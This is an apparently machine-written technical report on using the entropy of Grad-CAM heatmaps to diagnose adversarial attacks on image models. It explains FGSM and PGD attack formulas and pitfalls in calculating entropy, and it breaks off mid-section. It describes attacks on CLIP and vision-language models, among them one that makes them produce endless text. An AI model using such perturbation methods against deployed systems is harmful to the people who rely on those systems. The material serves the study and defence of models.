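# Entropy of Grad-CAM maps as a diagnosis of adversarial attacks on image models, and its limits

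## What is being measured, and what is it taken to show?

An adversarial attack on an image model is a small change to a picture, chosen by optimisation, that makes the model give a wrong answer. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heatmap over a picture, with bright regions where the picture supports a particular answer. Since at least 2018, researchers have compared how widely the bright area spreads before and after an attack, and have read a change as a sign of what the attack did inside the model. They often measure spread with entropy, a single number that is low when the brightness sits in one compact spot and high when it lies evenly over the whole picture.

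This interpretation is intuitive, but whether it is correct depends on how Grad-CAM computes the heatmap. When a heatmap that covered a dog spreads across the lawn after an attack, the model appears to have stopped relying on the dog.

### Feature maps and logits

Much of this work uses convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over its input. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and filters in late layers to parts of objects. The grids also get smaller in later layers. In the last convolutional layer they are 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16, an older network common in this literature, and 8 × 8 in Inception v3, so each cell covers a large patch of the picture. The numbers in all these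 grids, called activations, are the model's internal features, or its representation of the input.

The remaining layers turn the last feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits $y^c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'})}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest logit. Only the differences between logits affect this prediction, so an attacker can change it by lowering the correct class's logit, raising a wrong class's logit, or both.

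### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a perturbation that people can hardly see. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image, which suggests that the effect is not specific to one model.

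A much cheaper recipe followed a year later. Training a network means computing how its loss (a number that is large when the model gives the right class a low probability) changes with the network's weights, and adjusting the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjust the pixels to drive the loss up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

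$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, it changed how GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, classified a photograph of a panda. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a shallow classifier had an error rate of 99.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

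Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the large effect of such small changes to networks behaving almost linearly. A purely linear score is a sum of $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights have average size $m$, moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change to each value stays the same however large the picture is, but the effect on the score grows with $n$, which is about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

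A single gradient step is a crude way to increase the loss because the loss surface is curved. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated FGSM with small steps, clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its clean value after every step. They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. The one-step attack roughly halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest $\varepsilon$, but larger values added little until the noise began to destroy the image content. The iterated attacks used finer perturbations and fooled the model more often. In a targeted variant, the attacker computes the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of the true one and steps in the direction that lowers it.

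Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the iterated attack in its general form, projected gradient descent or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the perturbations the budget allows, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. FGSM is the case with one step. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image. The attacks ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

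Researchers still use both FGSM and PGD as tests. The detection experiments in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) include them alongside newer attacks. Larger models also remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on 300 photographs. Changing about 1% of an image's pixels, all of them on two crossing diagonal lines, cut the model's accuracy from 97% to 30%.

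### How a Grad-CAM map comes about

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed for networks with one particular kind of ending. Such a network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, and the logit is a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias term, and swapping the order of the two sums, gives

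$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right holds one number for each cell, and the average of these numbers is the logit. So for this kind of network, the map literally breaks down the logit by position.

Most networks do not end this way, and applying CAM to them means rebuilding and retraining them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got round this by using gradients where CAM uses the final weights. Their procedure starts with a choice of explained class $c$. The network processes the picture as usual, and a backward pass then computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. Each gradient gives the rate at which the logit would change if that one activation rose a little.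 The gradients are then averaged over positions, which leaves a single weight per feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, with negative values set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and cells with negative values probably belong to something else in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. The result is a coarse grid of, say, 14 × 14 cells. Interpolation enlarges it to the size of the picture, and users normally rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 for display.

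Suppose, for example, that the layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 2 in each of the bottom cells and zeros above. For the class "dog" the weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left, 0 in the top right and −0.5 in both bottom cells, so after ReLU only the top left cell is bright. For a different class with weights −0.25 and 0.5, the same feature maps give a Grad-CAM map that is bright along the bottom row.

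A Grad-CAM map is always a map for a particular class. The choice of class matters once an attack has succeeded, because the true class and the predicted class then differ. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) dealt with this by drawing separate maps for the predicted class, the true class and the wrong class that the attack produced.

On a network with the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that every gradient in feature map $k$ then equals $w_k^c / Z$, so the two maps differ only by a constant factor, which rescaling removes. For other networks, the averaged gradients do not break down the logit exactly, and researchers dispute whether the bright regions are still the ones the model used.

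### What Grad-CAM was for

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted Grad-CAM to give people a visual explanation of a model's decision that would separate the cat from the dog in a picture containing both. To test this, they showed crowd workers visualisations of pictures with two kinds of object and asked which object each visualisation explained. The workers were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with an earlier gradient method.

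A second use was finding faults in a model. The team trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. To test this, the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

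Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on adversarial images. They attacked VGG-16 until it gave a picture of a dog and a cat a probability above 0.9999 of being an airliner. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, which they counted in the method's favour as robustness to adversarial noise. This result seems odd beside later work that diagnoses attacks from the spread of the map, because that diagnosis only works if the attack changes the map.

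### "Attention" in two senses

Researchers who compare Grad-CAM maps often call them attention maps. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation* (Wu, Sang and colleagues, 2018) defines a picture's "attention map" as the output of Grad-CAM, although it studies Inception v3, a network with no attention mechanism.

In a transformer, "attention" has a technical meaning. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. In every layer, each token assigns self-attention weights to all the tokens. The weights sum to one and determine how much information that token takes from each one. The model uses these weights to compute its answer, but it never uses a Grad-CAM map, which comes from a separate backward pass for the class being explained.

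The shared name causes the most confusion with entropy, which can be computed for either a Grad-CAM map or a transformer's self-attention weights. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) computed the entropy of a vision transformer's self-attention weights on clean, blurred and noisy pictures. They averaged over all tokens and over the parallel sets of weights ("heads") in each layer to get one value per layer. The difference between clean and corrupted pictures changed sign from the early layers to the later ones. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of safety in models that reason over several images, also uses "attention entropy" to refer to self-attention weights, but only for the tokens in the model's answer. Neither study's entropy measures how widely a Grad-CAM map spreads. This report uses "map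 entropy" for the heatmap and "self-attention entropy" for the weights inside a transformer.

### The diagnostic argument

To get from a blurrier heatmap to a diagnosis of the attack takes four claims:

1. The map's spread changed between the clean image and the attacked one.
2. So the model relied on different parts of the image.
3. So the attack disrupted the model's internal features.
4. And that disruption caused the wrong answer.

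All four appear, in one form or another, in the 2018 paper by Wu and colleagues, though the authors hedge the last.

Claim 1 concerns the heatmap alone. A researcher can measure the map's spread by rescaling its values to sum to one and taking the entropy of the result. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark that uses another kind of saliency map, takes this entropy as its measure of "spatial dispersion". Many papers rely on visual inspection instead. Hu and colleagues show pairs of maps and describe the attacked ones as "more diffuse or displaced". These are two different changes, since a compact spot can move from the dog to the lawn without spreading out. Wu and colleagues measured displacement as the overlap between the brightest cells before and after the attack, and used example pictures to support their claim that the maps scatter.

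Claim 1 is enough for anyone who only wants to flag attacked images, because they just need a number that differs reliably between clean and attacked images, whatever the reason for the difference. For example, the detector in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) averages the entropy over small patches of a related kind of heatmap and compares the result with a threshold.

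The same paper also moves on to claim 2, which is about the model rather than the map, when it suggests that an attacked classifier "focuses on a broader region of the input". Such wording is common in current work. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), for example, presents Grad-CAM pictures as evidence that its method "effectively shifts the model's attention". Moving from the map to the model assumes that the map is faithful, meaning that it highlights only what the model used for its output.

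Claim 3 moves from regions of the picture to the activations that represent it. Hu and colleagues make this claim when they infer from their diffuse maps that the perturbation affects "internal discriminative features". Researchers can examine those features without a heatmap. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) records the activations of a network's second-to-last layer for each clean image and its attacked version, and places them as points in one three-dimensional space. It then measures how far the attack moves a point, relative to the typical distance between two clean points, and counts how often the clean version is still among the attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours. Measurements like these give "disrupted" a definite meaning, which claim 3 otherwise lacks.

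Claim 4 is causal. Wu and colleagues suggest, as "a possible explanation", that the perturbation misleads the prediction "by distracting and scattering the original attention". They also based a defence on this idea, training the network with a penalty for differences between its maps for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. *Hidden Tail* (2025) offers a looser version of the claim for an attack that makes vision-language models produce text without stopping. The maps were brighter and more diffuse for the attacked pictures than for the clean ones, and the researchers speculate that "attentional confusion" makes the endless output possible.

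A paper on attacks can also use Grad-CAM without relying on it this heavily. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) adds a secondary object to a picture to give the attack somewhere to act, and uses Grad-CAM to show which regions are associated with the prediction. It tests how much the added object matters to the model's answer by removing the object and measuring how the prediction changes.

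## How is the entropy of a Grad-CAM map calculated?

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a total is shared out. It works on a list of probabilities that add up to one. The cells of a Grad-CAM map do not add up to one, so the calculation starts by dividing each cell by the sum of all of them. With $L_i$ for the value in cell $i$ and $N$ for the number of cells:

$$p_i = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

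$H$ is the map entropy. A cell with $p_i = 0$ adds nothing, by the convention that $0 \log 0 = 0$. $H$ ranges from 0, when one cell holds all the brightness, to $\log N$, when all $N$ cells are equally bright. *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability* (Schöttl, 2020) applied this formula to Grad-CAM maps under the name "CAM entropy".

The maximum entropy depends on the grid size. A map of 7 × 7 cells can reach 5.61 bits and one of 14 × 14 cells 7.61 bits, so raw entropies are hard to compare between networks with different grid sizes. Some researchers therefore report the normalised entropy, $H / \log N$, which runs from 0 to 1.

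### A map of 49 cells

A Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 or DenseNet, two common convolutional networks, has 7 × 7 cells for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. If four cells have the value 1 and the other 45 have the value 0, each bright cell gets $p = 1/4$, and the entropy with logarithms to base 2 is exactly 2 bits out of a possible $\log_2 49 \approx 5.61$. The normalised entropy is $2/5.61 \approx 0.36$. A map with $k$ equally bright cells and nothing else has an entropy of $\log_2 k$, so $2^H$ can be read as an effective number of cells, which is 4 in this example.

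Raising the 45 dark cells to 0.1 increases the entropy to about 4.85 bits, as much as 29 equally bright cells would give. The sum of the cells rises from 4 to 8.5, and the dim background now holds 53% of it. A researcher who saw only the two entropies might conclude that the highlight had scattered over the picture, although the four bright cells are exactly where they were.

Map entropy is thus very sensitive to a faint, even background, and several routine processing steps add or remove one.

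### Rescaling before the division

Multiplying a map by a constant leaves its entropy unchanged, because the constant cancels in $p_i$, but subtracting a constant changes it. Software that prepares a heatmap for display usually subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the range, so that the colours run from 0 to 1. In the example, this turns the map with a background of 0.1 back into the one with a background of 0, and the entropy falls from 4.85 bits to 2. If ReLU has already set at least one cell to zero, the subtraction has no effect. Otherwise, the entropy depends on whether it is calculated before or after the subtraction.

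Schöttl warned that this rescaling can make a nearly flat map look as if the model made a firm decision. For a picture of a dog in the paper, the raw Grad-CAM values ranged only from 1.03 to 1.36, but the displayed map used the full range of colours from blue to red.

Softmax, which models apply to their logits, is a second way to get numbers that sum to one. *ConceptSplit* (2025), a study of image generators, applied softmax to averaged attention maps of 24 × 24 cells before taking their entropy. Those are not Grad-CAM maps, but the step works the same way on any grid. Softmax replaces each value $L_i$ with $e^{L_i}$ before dividing by the sum, so a cell at 0 still gets weight 1, and a cell at 1 gets only 2.72. The original four-cell map then has an entropy of about 5.52 bits, or 0.98 of the maximum. Any 49-cell map with values between 0 and 1 has an entropy of at least about 5.43 bits after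 softmax, so all such maps, from a single bright spot to a uniform map, fall within a range of less than 0.2 bits.

Softmax also makes the entropy depend on the scale of the map. If the four bright cells have the value 10 instead of 1, the softmax entropy drops to 2.01 bits, while dividing by the sum gives 2 bits in both cases. The scale depends on the sizes of the activations and gradients, and an attack can change both, so the softmax entropy may change even if the map's shape doesn't.

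The formula has a different meaning without dividing the cells by their sum. *Entropy Guided Adversarial Model for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) trains a network with a penalty on $-\sum P \log P$, computed on the class activation maps of both clean and adversarial images. The researchers expect a lower value to make the network highlight more of the object. This makes sense if each $P$ is a separate probability for its own cell, because $-P \log P$ is zero at both $P = 0$ and $P = 1$, so a map with $P = 1$ everywhere has a total of zero. If the cells must sum to one, lower entropy instead means a smaller highlight.

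### Empty maps

ReLU can leave a map with no positive cells. The cells then sum to zero, so normalizing the map by its sum gives 0/0, and its entropy is undefined.

If a Grad-CAM map is all zeros, normalizing it divides by zero and its entropy is undefined. Code that guards against division by zero returns a number anyway, and the number depends on the guard. Adding a tiny constant to the sum makes every $p_i$ zero, which gives an entropy of 0, the same as for a perfectly concentrated map. Adding the constant to every cell makes the map uniform, which gives $\log N$, the same as for a perfectly diffuse map. Normalizing with softmax also gives $\log N$.

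Empty maps may not be equally common in clean and attacked pictures. In a network with the final layers that class activation mapping requires, the logit is the average of the map before ReLU, apart from a constant. Only a class with a low logit can therefore have an empty map, and an attack can succeed by lowering the true class's logit. Dropping the empty maps without comment could remove mostly attacked pictures, and filling them in with 0 or $\log N$ could produce a difference in average entropy that comes from the code. It is safer to treat them as missing and report how many there were in each group.

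The entropy can also be the same for a nearly empty map and a bright one. If one cell has the value 0.001 and the rest are zero, the entropy is 0, as it would be if that cell had the value 100. Anyone who wants to know whether an attack made a map fainter or brighter has to record the sum of the cell values before dividing by it.

### Bits and nats

The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, also called shannons, and base $e$ gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The four-cell map has an entropy of 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats.

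Papers often omit the unit of entropy. *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (Piland, Czajka and Sweet, 2023) gives the maximum for a 7 × 7 map as 3.89, which is $\ln 49$, so its figures must be in nats. The average map entropy was 3.65 for the ordinary detector and 3.30 for one trained to match regions that people had marked as important. The paper correctly converts these to about 38 and 27 cells out of 49.

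*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025), a later paper from the same group, labels its entropy values with the wrong unit. To train models that give misleading heatmaps, Piland, Sweet and Czajka drew a target map with 28 of its 49 cells set to 1 and the rest to 0. They wanted its entropy to match an average from earlier work, which they quote as 3.35 "Shannons", and they report 3.33 for their own map. But 28 equal cells have an entropy of $\log_2 28 = 4.81$ shannons, and 3.33 is the value in nats. The mistake doesn't affect the map, because both of their numbers are in nats, but a reader who relied on the stated unit would reconstruct a highlight of 10 cells instead of 28.

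The base of the logarithm cancels in the normalised entropy, so this mistake cannot occur there, but normalised values have to be labelled as such. On 192 × 192 pictures like Schöttl's, the last layer of ResNet-50 has 6 × 6 cells, so the nearly flat dog map should have an entropy close to $\ln 36 = 3.58$ by the printed formula. The published value is 0.991, which suggests that the entropy was also scaled in a way the formula omits.

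### The size of the grid

Researchers can calculate the entropy of the small grid that Grad-CAM produces or of the enlarged map laid over the picture, and the two values differ. If software enlarges the 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels by copying each cell into a 32 × 32 block, every $p_i$ splits into 1,024 equal parts, which adds exactly $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. The entropy of the four-cell map rises from 2 bits to 12.

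Enlarging the map also raises the normalised entropy. The maximum entropy rises by 10 bits too, from 5.61 to 15.61, so the normalised entropy goes from 0.36 to 0.77 although the map looks the same. The gap between the entropy and its maximum stays at 3.61 bits, and the effective share of the map, $2^H / N$, stays at 8%.

Most software interpolates instead of copying, which blurs the edges of each cell and adds a little more entropy. With bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, a 2 × 2 block of bright cells away from the border has about 12.72 bits after resizing. Four bright cells that do not touch one another have about 13.44 bits, because each is blurred on every side. Both arrangements have exactly 2 bits on the original grid, so the difference comes from resizing. This is a good reason to compute entropy before enlarging the map.

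### Entropy does not depend on position

On the original grid, the formula sums one term per cell, so rearranging the cells doesn't change the entropy. It stays at 2 bits if the four bright cells move from the dog to the lawn, if they move to the four corners, or if all 49 cells are shuffled at random. Entropy therefore cannot show whether "the model's attention shifted to the background". It also cannot distinguish a compact spot from scattered specks, although high values are often described as "scattered".

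Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) make the same point about saliency maps in general in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. The paper proposes a less noisy version of integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. In an appendix, the researchers compare several scores of how concentrated a map is, including normalised entropy, and note that scrambling a map into what looks like random speckle leaves the entropy scores "exactly unchanged". A map concentrated on the object and a map concentrated on a few noisy pixels can therefore get similar scores, and a measure of location is needed to tell them apart.

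Their results contain such a pair. For each method, they measured how well the highlighted area matched a hand-labelled outline of the object, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. On ResNet-101, their new method had a normalised entropy of 0.87 and an IoU of 0.16, while an older method called IDGI had an entropy of 0.89 and an IoU of 0.02. Ordinary integrated gradients produced a far more diffuse map, with an entropy of 0.998, but its IoU was almost four times that of IDGI.

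Two maps of one picture can have nearly the same entropy but highlight different regions. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) predicted CLIP's representation of a picture from brain scans of people looking at it, both for standard CLIP and for versions trained to resist adversarial attacks. To map which regions mattered, the paper covered small patches of the picture and measured how much the match with the prediction fell. These are not Grad-CAM maps, but the paper calculated their entropy with the same formula. The average normalised entropy was 0.991 for standard CLIP and between 0.986 and 0.990 for the robust versions. However, the brightest 1% of pixels in the standard map and in a robust map had an average IoU below 0.1.

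For attacks, the relevant overlap is between the bright regions of the clean and attacked maps. Entropy and overlap can each change without the other. When the four bright cells move to the lawn, the overlap of the brightest four cells falls from 1 to 0 but entropy stays at 2 bits, so entropy alone doesn't show which regions the map now highlights. When the background rises to 0.1, entropy rises from 2 bits to 4.85 but the overlap stays at 1, so overlap alone can miss that a map has become more diffuse.

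Measuring overlap also requires choosing what fraction of cells counts as bright. In the CLIP study, the average IoU between the standard and robust maps rose to between 0.23 and 0.31 when the researchers used the brightest 20% of pixels. Two random selections of 20% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.11, so the maps agree less than those values suggest.

### The Gini index and coarser grids

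Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth, and it works just as well on the brightness of cells. It is 0 when all cells are equal and approaches 1 when one cell has everything, so it runs in the opposite direction to entropy. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, sort the values from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, and define it as

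$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

They checked fifteen measures of concentration against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. Concentration should fall when brightness moves from a bright cell to a dimmer one without reversing their order, or when the same amount is added to every cell. It should stay the same when all cells are multiplied by a constant or the whole set is duplicated. It should rise when empty cells are added or one cell becomes overwhelmingly bright.

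Their conclusion about entropy does not apply to map entropy, because their versions use squared values. With the formula used here, normalised map entropy fails only one of the same requirements, duplication, which is the same problem as enlarging the map. The Gini index of the four-cell map, by contrast, stays at 0.92 when the map is copied from the 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224.

| Version of the map | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Gini index |
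|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells at 1, the rest at 0 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| The same four cells, moved or scrambled | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| The rest raised to 0.1 | 4.85 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| First map after softmax | 5.52 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| First map copied up to 224 × 224 | 12.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| All cells equal | 5.61 | 1.00 | 0 |

Like entropy, the Gini index doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. Hurley and Rickard list this as a basic condition that any measure of sparsity should meet. The condition is reasonable for a list of numbers, but people also want to know where a heatmap is concentrated, and neither measure captures that.

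The two measures can also rank maps differently. If one cell of a 49-cell map holds half the brightness and the other 48 share the rest equally, the map has an entropy of 3.79 bits and a Gini index of 0.48. A second map with 24 equal cells and 25 empty ones has an entropy of 4.58 bits and a Gini index of 0.51. The first map is therefore more concentrated by entropy but less concentrated by the Gini index. The measures also disagreed on real maps in the comparison by Myana and colleagues, where their new method had the lowest entropy on all six models but IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of them. They attribute this to a few extremely bright pixels in the IDGI maps, which raise the Gini index, and a busy background, which raises the entropy. They also computed the two scores on different renderings of each map, so some of the disagreement may come from the processing.

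To recover some information about position, a researcher can measure entropy on coarser and coarser versions of the map. On an 8 × 8 grid, for example, they can merge each 2 × 2 block of cells into one. A map with four equally bright cells has an entropy of 2 bits before merging, wherever the cells are. After merging, the entropy falls to 0 if the four cells fill one block, but stays at 2 bits if they are in different blocks. The result depends on where the block boundaries fall, because a compact spot that straddles four blocks also gives 2 bits. Entropy still doesn't show whether a spot is on the dog or the lawn.

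Bok and colleagues used this method after finding that their full-resolution entropies were all close to the maximum, which hid differences between the models. They merged pixels by keeping the largest value in each block and recalculated the entropy at several block sizes. As the grid became coarser, the entropy stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP but fell for the robust versions, which suggests that the robust versions' bright pixels were more clustered. Averaging the pixels in each block gave the same contrast between the models, and so did the Gini index.

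Other measures take location into account. Schöttl treats the rescaled map as a probability distribution over the picture and computes the area of an ellipse that describes its extent. The area grows when bright cells move apart. Muşat and Andonie (2021), in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, score Grad-CAM maps by the entropy of neighbouring pairs of pixels. Attack detectors have also used other measures of spread, such as the interquartile range.

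### An older use of entropy

Researchers used entropy to score the quality of heatmaps before they used it to diagnose adversarial attacks. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argued that a good heatmap should highlight only the relevant parts of a picture, so it should have low "complexity". They measured complexity by the size of the heatmap as a compressed image file and by MATLAB's entropy function. The method they favoured, layer-wise relevance propagation, had the lowest complexity on both measures. Its heatmaps took up about 154 kilobytes on average, against 164 to 183 for the two alternatives.

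MATLAB's function counts how many pixels have each of 256 grey levels and takes the entropy of those counts, which is not the same as map entropy. A uniform map has only one grey level, so its grey-level entropy is 0, whereas its map entropy is the maximum. The four-cell map has a grey-level entropy of 0.41 bits, which doesn't change when the background rises to 0.1, because the map still has two grey levels in the same proportions. *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), credits the sum-to-one formula to Samek and colleagues. A paper that cites the 2015 work for its entropy may therefore have used either calculation.

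Samek and colleagues treated complexity as a secondary criterion. Their main test destroyed the highlighted regions and measured how far the model's score fell. They also pointed out that the evidence for a class need not be in one place and may be almost everywhere in a cluttered scene, so a diffuse map can be accurate.

Later researchers trained models to lower this score. Schöttl added map entropy to the training loss of a ResNet-50, hypothesizing that sharper maps are easier to interpret. The maps became smaller and more distinct, but accuracy fell slightly. Piland, Czajka and Sweet tried several such penalties on their detectors of synthetic faces. Lowering the entropy improved performance up to a point, with the best results at about 2.0 to 2.5 nats, equivalent to 7 to 12 of the 49 cells. Below that, performance was generally worse and varied more between training runs. Their experiment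 was about training rather than attacks, but it does not support the assumption that lower entropy is always better.

### What a paper has to state

Because of all these choices, a figure such as "entropy rose from 0.36 to 0.77" means little by itself. In the example above, that change came from enlarging the map. A reader needs at least the following to interpret or reproduce an entropy:

- The layer, which sets the size of the grid and with it the maximum entropy.
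- The explained class, both for the clean picture and for the attacked one.
- The normalisation, including whether the code subtracted the minimum first, whether it used the sum or softmax, and what it did with empty maps.
- The resolution at which the researchers computed the entropy, and the method of enlargement if they enlarged the map first.
- The base of the logarithm, or a clear statement that the figure is a fraction of the maximum.

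A paper can state most of the settings for this calculation in a couple of sentences. Jiang and colleagues don't compute entropy, but they state that they use the network's last convolutional block, compute the map for the attack's target class, and enlarge it to the input size by bilinear interpolation. Computing an entropy from their maps would also require specifying the normalisation and the base of the logarithm.

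## What happens to the maps when a model is attacked?

Studies that compare maps before and after an attack have reported bright regions that move, spread, shrink or barely change. Most of these studies measured movement or overall similarity, or compared a few pictures by eye, and very few calculated the maps' entropy.

### How far the bright cells move

In 2018, Wu and colleagues attacked the 38,245 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that Inception v3 classified correctly. They used StepLL, a form of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The attack changed the predicted class for 74.1% of these images.

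Each Grad-CAM map had 8 × 8 cells. For every image, Wu and colleagues selected the same number of brightest cells from the clean map and the attacked map and calculated the IoU of the two selections. The last column gives the approximate IoU expected for two random selections.

| Brightest cells kept, out of 64 | IoU, attack succeeded | IoU, attack failed | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
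| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

Two maps that share three of their five brightest cells have an IoU of 0.43, and two that share four have an IoU of 0.67. So of the five brightest cells, about three typically remained in the top five after a successful attack, and between three and four did after a failed one. The bright region moved in both cases, but further when the attack succeeded.

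This measure cannot detect spreading, because both selections always contain the same number of cells. Wu and colleagues describe the bright area in their example pictures as both shrinking and scattering, but they left the scattering for a future study. Their description leaves the direction of any entropy change open, because shrinking lowers the entropy and scattering alone does not change it.

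The paper also doesn't specify which class the maps explain in its overlap measurements. It mentions the true class only for one set of example pictures. If the measurements used the predicted class, the two maps being compared would explain different classes after a successful attack but the same class after a failed one. That difference alone could lower the overlap for successful attacks.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the attack step. After one, two and three rounds, the attack had succeeded on 74.1%, 96.8% and 98.1% of the images, and the average overlap for those images was 0.451, 0.277 and 0.209. The overlap kept falling between the second and third rounds, although the attack succeeded on few additional images. By the third round, the pictures were visibly different from the originals. The overlap therefore seems to depend on the size of the perturbation as well as on whether the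 model was wrong.

Even before the attack, the maps matched the object slightly less well in the images that proved vulnerable. Wu and colleagues compared each clean map with the hand-drawn box around the object and found an average IoU of 0.647 for images on which the attack later succeeded and 0.701 for the others. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images with an IoU below 0.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model is easier to fool when it relies on regions outside the object. Other properties of the images could also explain the difference. For example, small objects might be both harder for a coarse map to outline and easier to attack.

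A second comparison checked whether the result depended on Grad-CAM by using LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture. For the eight most important regions of each picture, the overlap was 0.138 after successful attacks and 0.212 after failed ones. As with Grad-CAM, the overlap was lower after successful attacks, so gradients alone cannot explain the difference. But LIME relies on random sampling, so two runs on the same unchanged picture can disagree, which may account for some of the low overlap.

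### Maps for the true class and for the wrong one

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* shows how much the maps depend on the class being explained. The researchers attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used PGD and a pixel attack, which makes large changes to only a few pixels. They compared the maps by eye, without taking any measurements.

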